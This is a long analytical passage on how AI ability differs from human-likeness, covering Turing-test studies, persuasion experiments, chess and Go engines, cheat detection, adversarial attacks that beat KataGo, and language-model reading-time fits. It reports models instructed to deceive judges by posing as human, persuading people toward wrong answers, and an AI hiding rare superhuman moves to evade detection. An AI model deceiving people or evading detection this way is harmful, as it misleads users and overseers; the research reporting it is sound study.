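GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played with two sets of instructions. The basic one told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as what the study paid. The persona version also told the model to play a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier round.

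The win rates were as follows.

| System | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%. Hayes and Ford had objected to this kind of design because a careless experiment also finds no difference. ELIZA's low score is a partial answer to this objection, since judges who were only guessing would have picked it half the time. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate with the persona is a better answer because it is clearly different from chance, although in an unexpected direction.

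The students were harder to fool than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus slang and places to have lunch. They still chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

### The same model at 36% and 73%

GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when its instructions told it to act like a shy young person with an interest in the internet, though its knowledge and reasoning ability stayed the same. Without the persona, it did not score significantly higher with either group of judges than ELIZA, a vastly less capable chatbot from the 1960s. Win rates are therefore not a measure of ability, since they would make GPT-4.5 both about as able as ELIZA and more able than most people.

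Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the pass, because every AI system needs programming or instructions of some kind, and a developer could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That seems right, since the question was whether the system could be mistaken for a person, and it could. But the win rate reflects the model and its instructions together.

It is debatable whether the model or the researchers deserved credit for the disguise. The basic instructions told GPT-4.5 the goal, but it failed to work out how to achieve it. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models had the ability to appear human-like, but perhaps not "the ability to figure out what it would take". A newer model could work that out. *Cultural Competence in Context* (May 2026) reports a prompt that ChatGPT 5.2 suggested for the machine player when given a description of the planned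 experiment. The prompt sets the aim of seeming like a credible ordinary person, not an intelligent or helpful one. It recommends small hesitations, forgotten details and some inconsistency, and warns against understanding everything "too quickly and perfectly".

With those instructions, ChatGPT 5.2 played against people in Finland, in Finnish. The researchers had predicted that it would fail, because models have seen less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs much from the written language. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which is no better than chance. The sample is small, and the model had the length of the human's answer and could match it, but it had written its own list of weaknesses to display.

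### What the judges asked about

Turing imagined a judge who asked about sums, chess and poetry. The judges in San Diego made small talk in 61% of games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games, and asked whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, including with questions about current events.

The judges' reasons for their verdicts follow the same pattern. They most often cited writing style, such as a typing error or a "humanly" turn of phrase, and next most often how smoothly the conversation went. Yet some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who cited a witness's ignorance. One judge correctly identified the human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

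The penalty for excess skill shows up in real games. The machines had to hide what they knew, as a strong chess program has to hide its strength to pass for a person. A judge who noticed a gap in a player's knowledge had good reason to think the player was human. But the penalty rarely applied, because most judges didn't test knowledge.

The judges chose their own questions, so these figures don't prove that asking about knowledge would help everyone. The most successful tactics were typing something bizarre and using a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as a command to ignore them. These tactics may work because they give models unfamiliar input, or the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway.

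### Why a machine can score above 50%

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human 73% of the time, so it must have behaved differently from the people it competed against in some way that affected the verdicts. Reversing every verdict would have correctly identified it as the machine 73% of the time. On a strict reading, therefore, GPT-4.5 failed the test of indistinguishability because it scored too high.

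Jones and Bergen's explanation is that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI, and so measures human-likeness only indirectly. Suppose that judges believe people write casually and machines write formally, and so always choose the more casual witness. A machine that writes more casually than 73% of people will win 73% of its games, and one that writes more casually than anyone alive will win all of them, even though a judge who knew how people really write would catch it every time. The score doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence in either case, so it can't show that the machine is more intelligent than a human.

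In the Finnish experiment, for example, judges cited colloquial language as their reason in 23 rounds of questioning, and they always took it as a sign of a person. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the other six. Some judges in San Diego picked even ELIZA as the human, because it was sarcastic or because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

This makes me doubt Jones and Bergen's argument that a machine can fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed through superficial tricks alone. They reason that, to succeed, it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. But if enough judges rely on the same superficial cue, a machine that gets the cue right can beat people who don't. The machine still needs to hold a coherent conversation, as ELIZA's overall score shows, but beyond that, small matters of style may decide the result.

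Jones and Bergen also defend scores above 50%. People differ in how human they seem to strangers, so some people would also win most of their games against other people. On this view, GPT-4.5 resembled an unusually convincing person. They add that the human players might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This defence is reasonable for a single game, but over many games a judge who kept meeting the same shy teenager would soon become suspicious.

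The conversations contained evidence that the human judges missed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the San Diego games. The human judges had been correct on 55% of these pairs. The language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were correct on 78% and 76%, and GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical traces of AI writing, was correct on 89%.

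The language models were also worse at identifying the machine when it had a persona. Claude Opus 4.6 identified it in 96% of pairs without a persona but only 59% with one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%, and human judges fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero was hardly affected, which suggests that the persona changed how the model seemed without removing the statistical traces in its writing. But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, whose writing isn't like a modern language model's, while both language models identified ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues caution that their best judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have been trained on text from those models.

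Judges' expectations can also go out of date. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers to their story questions were much longer than people's, so judges who treated length as a sign of AI did well. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but many judges still relied on length and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which had become better clues. A win rate can therefore rise because a model has changed in ways judges haven't noticed yet, and fall again once they learn.

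### Longer chats and more capable models

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific workers and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. In 396 games, GPT-5 had a win rate of 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra time evidently helped judges spot ELIZA, but they still couldn't pick out the two language models.

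GPT-5 was the more advanced model, yet it scored 17 points below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had achieved with Prolific workers. The longer conversations may account for part of the difference, since LLaMa's score also fell, from 65% to 56%. But GPT-5 beat LLaMa by only 4 points, whereas GPT-4.5 had beaten it by 11. These gaps are too uncertain to show that GPT-5 was worse at imitating people, but they give no sign that its greater ability helped.

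Other experiments have found a similarly loose connection between a model's general ability and how well it passes for human. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and several language models talked in group chats. People were best at spotting the largest model, but there was no clear relationship overall between a model's size and how often people identified it. The models' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, which probably made them easier to spot. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 72,000 trials on six kinds of task, including conversation and image captions. A system's success at imitation had very little to do with its scores on the usual measures of AI performance.

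Ability still matters. No persona would have let ELIZA win 73% of games, because it can't follow a conversation. Once a model can follow a conversation well enough for the judges it faces, further gains in mathematics, programming or science have no obvious effect on its win rate.

### Counterfeit people

A high win rate is still direct evidence of one dangerous ability, passing as a person. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. They borrow the phrase "counterfeit people" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote about the problem in 2023. Counterfeit money does harm beyond each fraud because it makes people distrust real money. Similarly, if strangers online may well be machines, people have less reason to trust the ones who are human.

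The test also measures a kind of deception. Jones told UC San Diego that for the models it is "a game about lying", and that they seem to be very good at it. Bergen said that many people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products. A single operator could run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, far more than the few conversations a human fraudster can keep up.

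A ceiling at human level is not much of a problem for this danger. An impostor only has to convince its victim that it is human, so a machine that already passes has little to gain from a closer resemblance. After that, the harm depends on how many people the machine can reach, what each conversation costs, and what it can get them to do, none of which a win rate measures.

The experiments may well understate how easily a machine could deceive someone in ordinary life. The judges knew that one of their two partners was an AI, and their only task was to identify it, whereas a person who gets a message from a stranger usually isn't looking for a machine. In other respects, the tests were too easy for the machines. The machines didn't have to impersonate a specific person, and the conversations lasted 15 minutes at most, so the tests don't show whether a model could pass as a victim's sister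 or keep up a false identity for a month.

Voice was also harder to fake, at least until recently. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations. Human judges classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly, compared with 63% for the best of nine AI judges. Hager and colleagues found the reverse for text, where AI judges did better than people.

"A game about lying" is also a limited test of a model's honesty. The researchers told the models to deceive the judges, and the lie was always that the model was human. A good score shows that a model can pretend to be human when asked, but not whether it would lie without instructions or could mislead its developers about its plans while they read its records.

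### Persuasion without a disguise

Getting people to do things is a separate ability from seeming human, and may not require it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on short online debates in which 900 people each faced either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the comparisons that weren't tied. Without them, it did about as well as people.

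In these debates, participants who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three times out of four, so it would have done badly in a Turing test. It still changed people's minds at least as well as human opponents did. Participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's side. Perhaps they found it less embarrassing to give way to a machine, or perhaps people who had lost an argument decided afterwards that their opponent must have been one.

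Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People took an online quiz while a persuader chatted with them and tried to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The human persuaders could earn money by succeeding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, got people to follow its advice more often than the human persuaders did, whether true or false. When it steered people towards wrong answers, they scored lower and earned less.

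The first experiment measured changes of opinion and the second counted the answers people gave. Neither asked a judge to decide who seemed human. A machine could score higher than the best human persuader on both scales.

Some kinds of persuasion depend on passing as a person. A romance fraud usually fails once the victim learns that the partner is a machine, and a fake grassroots campaign fails if everyone can see that its supporters are bots. A Turing test measures an ability that these schemes need. But a machine that uses well-chosen arguments can persuade people who know it is a machine, so its win rate in a Turing test would not show how persuasive it was.

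## Chess and Go programs: strength and human-likeness measured separately

Researchers can measure how well a chess program plays separately from how much it plays like a person. Ratings measure strength, and online archives of hundreds of millions of games let researchers compare a program's moves with people's. They can then check whether a program becomes less like people as it gets stronger. A win rate in a chat test can't show this, because it combines strength and human-likeness in one number.

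### Elo ratings

Chess organisations express a player's strength as an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The ratings of two players predict how they will score against each other. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, player A's expected score against player B is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 rating points gives 0.64, so the stronger player should score about 64 points in 100 games. A lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game, both ratings move by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and the expected score. If the multiple is 20, a player with a 100-point lead gains 7 rating points for a win and drops 13 for a loss.

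Nothing in the Elo formula refers to people, so the scale has no human ceiling. A program that always beats the world champion can still gain points by beating other programs. But measuring its strength accurately requires opponents close to its own level. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 99% and a lead of 1,200 gives 99.9%, so a 100-game match against the world champion could hardly tell two such programs apart. If a program won every game, the results would set only a lower limit on its rating. Programmers avoid this problem by having programs play one another. Perfect play does set an upper limit on strength in chess, but that limit doesn't depend on human ability.

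Only differences in rating affect the prediction, so ratings can be compared only among players who have met or have opponents in common. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) rated several chess networks by playing 200 games between each pair and fixing one network's rating at a value from earlier work. Their best network also solved 97.2% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and they note that the puzzle set is close to saturation. Games between programs avoid this problem as long as a better program can still win.

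### Predicting the move a person played

Researchers measure a chess program's human-likeness by its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which it picks the move that the person played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested three families of programs this way.

Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. The researchers tested 15 versions of it, each with a different limit on how many moves ahead it could look. Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against itself, and they tested eight versions from different stages of its training. They built the third program, Maia, from the same kind of neural network as Leela, but trained it to predict people's moves rather than to win. Each of Maia's nine versions learned from 12 million games between people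 of similar strength.

The test positions came from the website Lichess, where the average rating was 1525. Nine sets covered players with ratings from the 1100s to the 1900s, and each held about 500,000 positions. The researchers left out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with little time left.

Each program did best against a particular group of players. The table gives those best results for some of the versions.

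| Program | Best accuracy | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900s |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100s |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900s |
| Maia, trained on players in the 1100s | 50.8% | 1200s |
| Maia, trained on players in the 1900s | 52.9% | 1900s |

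Across all the groups of players, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves.

In tests of Stockfish and Leela, the full-strength engines matched human play better than weakened versions that people can beat. The difference was small for Stockfish, but it held even for fairly weak players. The strongest Stockfish tested, which beginners could not beat, was therefore the best version of Stockfish for predicting a beginner's next move.

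Many positions have one obviously good move, such as taking back a piece, and both a beginner and a superhuman engine will find it. All the programs predicted people's moves better when one move was clearly best. A weakened engine is poor at predicting people's mistakes because it goes wrong in different places. An engine that looks one move ahead misses nothing within that move and everything beyond it, whereas a person may overlook an attack on the queen while following a sensible ten-move plan. Turing had warned that a machine's deliberate mistakes might be of a kind people don't make, and anyone who weakens a game bot to make it seem human faces the same problem.

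Strength and human-likeness were largely separate in these engines. Stockfish at depths 11, 13 and 15 differed considerably in strength but had almost the same accuracy at predicting human moves. Leela's accuracy rose a lot with strength, but its weakest version played only slightly better than random, and almost any improvement on random play brings a program closer to people. Maia, which doesn't try to find the best move, was more accurate than every version of both engines. Letting Maia search ahead, as strong engines do, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

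Superhuman programs don't all play alike. The strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish in the test chose the same move in 47% of positions, about as often as Leela matched people's moves. Any two versions of Maia chose the same move at least 65% of the time. A low match with people therefore doesn't identify a particular "machine style", and it isn't a sign of strength.

### Maia-3 and the strongest players

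Programs have become better at predicting human chess moves since 2020. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3, from May 2026, matches the human's move in 57.1% of about 884,000 test positions. The original Maia, from 2020, scores 51.6% on the same positions. GPT-3.5, a general language model from 2022, scores slightly higher than the original Maia, at 53.7%, although it was trained mainly to predict text.

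The design behind Maia-3 also made the chess engine Leela stronger. It is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and takes each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input. When Monroe and colleagues put a network of this design into Leela, the engine gained over 100 Elo points. Stockfish had gained about 46 points in 14 months of development between two recent versions. Leela with the new design later beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer chess tournament and won two others. The two networks share an architecture, but Maia-3 was trained on people's games and Leela's network on Leela's games against itself. The result shows that a better design can improve both strength and human-likeness, though not that one network can be the best at both.

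Nobody knows how high move-matching accuracy could go, but it can't reach 100%, because people differ and the same person may choose differently on another day. Move-matching also measures something slightly different from passing for human. Suppose that 60% of players in a position choose move A and the other 40% choose B. A program that always plays A matches people 60% of the time. One that plays A and B in the human proportions matches them only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), yet no judge could tell it from a person. Over many games, a judge could identify the first program, despite its higher accuracy, because it never plays B.

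Strength and resemblance are more closely related when the people being predicted are the very best players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, took the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked most likely, had Stockfish evaluate each one, and trained a small network to combine the two sources. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was largest where Maia-3's top move had a tactical flaw that the player avoided, which suggests that top players calculate and that an engine's calculations help predict what they will play. Only 105 players had ratings that high, but for 91% of them the combined program gave the moves they played a higher probability, on average, than Maia-3 did. In 2020, adding search had made Maia worse at predicting ordinary players, but Carlson's network could learn how much weight to give the engine's evaluations, and the players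 it predicted were much stronger.

### Excess skill as evidence of cheating

Chess sites have to identify people who secretly play an engine's moves. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules. Some belonged to grandmasters. Detection methods often rely heavily on a player making many excellent moves that are hard to find. In effect, these are indistinguishability tests that count skill beyond the expected human range as evidence of a machine.

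To detect cheating, it is better to estimate how likely someone of the player's rating would be to find a move than to count how often the player agrees with an engine, because honest players often agree with engines too. Keren notes that models like Maia can provide this baseline, as can the player's own earlier games.

Suppose that honest players of a certain rating find a particular kind of move 10% of the time, and that a cheat with an engine always finds it. Each such move multiplies the odds of cheating by ten, so three independent ones multiply them by 1,000. If one player in 100 cheats, the odds that a player who found three such moves cheated are only about 10 to 1, because honest players far outnumber cheats and a few of them will get lucky. For a world champion who finds such moves 80% of the time, three of them would only double the odds, because a strong move is evidence of cheating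 only if it is surprising for that particular player.

This gives cheats a reason to use the engine sparingly. To measure how much they could still gain, Keren had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a rating of 1500 and let a copy rated 3190, well above the world champion, choose a few of White's moves. White's average score without help was about 0.51. One move from the stronger copy at a random moment hardly changed it, but one at a well-chosen moment raised it to about 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. By the Elo formula, those scores correspond to leads of roughly 150 and 265 points. Keren has not yet tested the method on people, but in these engine games a player could gain a large advantage by showing superhuman skill only once or twice.

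That makes superhuman ability harder to detect from behaviour. A detector based on steady runs of brilliant moves will miss a player who makes 38 ordinary moves and two superhuman ones that decide the game. If other kinds of competition work the same way, an AI system could gain a decisive advantage from a few choices while nearly everything else it did looked human.

Bots and cheating also contaminate the human games used for comparison. Carlson found that openly labelled bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's terms made up 76% to 98% of the unfiltered Lichess data for ratings above 3000. A researcher who took these games as examples of how the best people play would mostly have been comparing a program with other programs.

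### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A program's strange moves may come from knowledge that people could learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that reached superhuman strength in chess by training only on games against itself.

The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. These positions pointed them to things the program had learned late in training. In each position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with inferior lines it had also examined. The network internally represents each position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that was higher all along the preferred line than along the inferior ones. They treated each such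 set of weights as a candidate concept, a possible reason for AlphaZero's choice.

Most of the candidate concepts were of no use for teaching people, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where the concept applied. This version studied some of those positions and was then tested on new ones. The researchers kept a concept only if this helped more than studying random positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Some of the rejects were probably noise, and others may have been real knowledge that is hard to teach. The second filter kept a concept only if the patterns inside the network that arise in AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than those that arise in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

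Four grandmasters took part: the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

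| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards. They called some of the ideas clever, and one player called a plan "not natural". In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked a pawn's square with a bishop only to provoke the pawn's advance, then retreated the bishop. The advance left a weakness, which in one line made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two lesser pieces several moves later. In another puzzle, AlphaZero pushed the pawns in front of its own king to gain space, which chess teachers usually warn against.

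The evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts is encouraging but limited. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle after the teaching than before. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's lines, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final phase. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general preferences, such as valuing space above material, rather than the particular concepts. One player found the right move for a concept before the teaching but missed a similar one afterwards. Because the researchers selected teachable concepts, the scores don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

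Still, the study shows that people can acquire skills that were once alien to them. Grandmasters learned to find some of the moves that would have counted against AlphaZero in a test of resemblance to grandmasters.

### Professionals who play more like the engines

If people learn from machines, the human reference changes. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. The researchers measured strategic tension, or how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another. They added stones at random, used the Go program KataGo to estimate how this changed control of the board, and recorded which areas changed together. When tension is high, a player can't settle one area without affecting several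 others.

Tension in professional games stayed roughly level until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. The peak followed the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the champion Lee Sedol, but the rise began well before that, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. Recent professionals are close to Leela Zero, a superhuman Go program, on this measure. High tension doesn't mean skill, since random moves produce more of it than good play for most of the game, and beginners produce more than masters. But if professionals really have moved closer to the engines, a program that never changed could score better for resemblance against today's professionals than against those of 2005, so a resemblance score might rise only because people had changed.

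Professionals still haven't caught up with the best Go programs in strength. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he needed a handicap because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points of territory according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't think during his turns. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, according to a South Korean report, 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026).

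Such handicaps let researchers keep measuring the gap in strength after games without a handicap have become one-sided. Three games give only a rough estimate, but under those time limits KataGo seems to be about two stones stronger than the best human player.

### The cyclic attack

An expert well below Shin's level had already beaten a customised version of KataGo, the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server, after giving it a nine-stone start. A professional with that start would be virtually certain to beat anyone, human or machine. Without a handicap, the expert won 14 of 15 games against the bot.

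The expert had worked on *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) and had learned the method from a program the team trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could feed any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but not how the network worked inside. The first version beat KataGo when it played without looking ahead, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind. The team added a rule that prevented this and trained a new attacker, which found a deeper weakness.

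A group of stones in Go is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human amateur would see the danger and could easily avoid it.

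More thinking time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. KataGo's strength depends partly on how many positions it examines before each move, counted in "visits". At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any person, and the attacker won 97% of games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a saving move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

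Elo ratings assume that one number can describe a player's strength against everyone, and the attacker breaks this assumption. Its 97% score against KataGo implies that it is about 600 points stronger, but it loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. No set of ratings can fit all four results. KataGo's rating accurately predicts how it will do against ordinary opponents, but not against someone who knows about the ring.

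### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

The same research group followed up with *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which tested three defences and beat them all with newly trained attackers.

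One defence was the developers' own training, which by then had been running for much longer. A new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the group's summary of the work. The developers added this attacker's positions to the training, but another attacker then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and lets the attacker revive a dead group of its own.

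For the next defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42% of games against it, even at 65,536 visits. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that a separate attacker, trained without the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence helped against a low-effort attack, provided KataGo searched enough before each move.

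Last, they considered whether the fault lay in KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small patches. To test this, they built a Go program around a transformer. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes its strength as just short of superhuman, and it too lost consistently to a version of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself never faces an opponent that exploits a mistake they all share.

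Several serious attempts had not removed this weakness from a superhuman program, even though it is easy to describe and a beginner can learn to avoid it. These results only go up to May 2024, so they don't settle whether today's KataGo still has the weakness.

### Judging an uneven profile

KataGo's blind spot rarely affects ordinary games because opponents don't normally build these rings. Enthusiasts and professionals used the program for years, apparently without anyone exploiting the flaw. Its average play stayed far above human level even though its worst play was below an amateur's.

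In a test of resemblance, a judge could use this flaw to identify KataGo. If human players always defended the ring in time and KataGo lost it in 14 games out of 15, a judge who tried the attack once could tell the program from a person about 97% of the time. A judge could also identify KataGo by moves too good for any human, and the score wouldn't show whether the judge had relied on the flaw or on those moves.

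Amateurs' knowledge can defeat a superhuman Go program, but this gives only limited support to the hope that people will always find some trick that works against a dangerous AI. The expert won without a computer's help, but finding the trick took a specially trained program, about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, unlimited practice games and free access to KataGo's network. People facing a hostile system might have none of these, and they might not get a second game. Wang and colleagues also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

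How much a weakness matters depends largely on who chooses the situation. An AI system that attacks computer networks can pick targets that suit its strengths, so a bizarre failure elsewhere does little to protect its victims. When the system is the defender, for example by screening transactions for fraud, the attackers choose, and they will look for a weakness equivalent to the ring. An average over many tasks, or a comparison with a typical person, would miss both how dangerous such an uneven system can be in attack and how unreliable it can be in defense.

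Anyone assessing such a system needs to know the best it can do on each harmful task, and how badly it can fail when someone tries to make it fail. Tseng and colleagues propose ways to measure this vulnerability: whether a program makes losing blunders that a person wouldn't, how much computing power it takes to train an attacker that beats it, and whether extra thinking time overcomes the weakness. None of these measures has a ceiling at human strength, but they work better for proving that a weakness exists than for ruling one out. For example, KataGo looked safe after its first repair until the researchers retrained the attacker.

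## Language and vision models that pass human accuracy

In chess programs, strength and resemblance to people turned out to be largely separate. Weaker language and vision models did become more human-like as they improved, perhaps because they learn from text that people wrote and photographs that people labelled. In stronger models the trend weakened, and on several measures it reversed, so a resemblance score may not be a fair guide to their ability. These findings come from comparing models with the time people spend reading each word, with the activity of monkeys' brain cells, and with the parts of a picture that people use to recognise an object.

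### Guessing the next word

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages from the web, as language models do in training. Participants saw the correct token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 (2020) scored 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which takes about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

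Part of the gap arose because people aren't used to dividing text into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may do better because they store more general knowledge than people, and that a model can predict well and still plan poorly.

A single guess also doesn't show how confident the player is, so the researchers ran another experiment with 54 people. Each question showed the true next token beside one that the small model GPT-2 had produced, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. The probability a person gives the true token can be calculated from comparisons like this. If someone thinks the true token is twice as likely as one alternative and four times as likely as another, and rules out everything else, they give it a probability of 1 / (1 + ½ +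 ¼), or 57%. People did worse than GPT-2 in this experiment too. But some found the scoring hard to understand, and participants could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

These small models wrote far less coherently than people, which fits Yudkowsky's point that predicting text is a different task from writing it.

### Surprisal and reading times

People read more slowly when they reach a word they don't expect, so researchers can compare a model's expectations with a reader's. They use a quantity called surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word:

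surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words).

A word with a probability of ½ has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, surprisal is the loss that a language model is trained to reduce.

To measure reading times, researchers track people's eyes or have them press a button to reveal each word. They then fit an equation that predicts the time spent on each word from simple properties such as its length and its position in the sentence. Finally, they add the model's surprisal to the equation and calculate

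improvement = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it.

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the equation assigns to people's measured reading times. A larger improvement means that the model's predictions are a better guide to where readers slow down.

*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* tested more than two dozen older, weaker models and found that those better at predicting text were generally also better at predicting reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the opposite in newer models. It tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, against the reading times of 181 people who read short stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In every family and for both kinds of text, the smallest model fit the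 reading times best, and the fit got worse with each larger model.

The larger models predicted names, other nouns and adjectives too well to match human reading times. After "Elvis", for example, a model can easily predict "Presley", but people take extra time over a famous name because it brings so much to mind. In the groups of nouns and adjectives that contributed most to the trend, average surprisal typically fell by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models, which means the largest models gave these words more than four times the probability. As a result, the equations predicted that people would read these words faster than they did.

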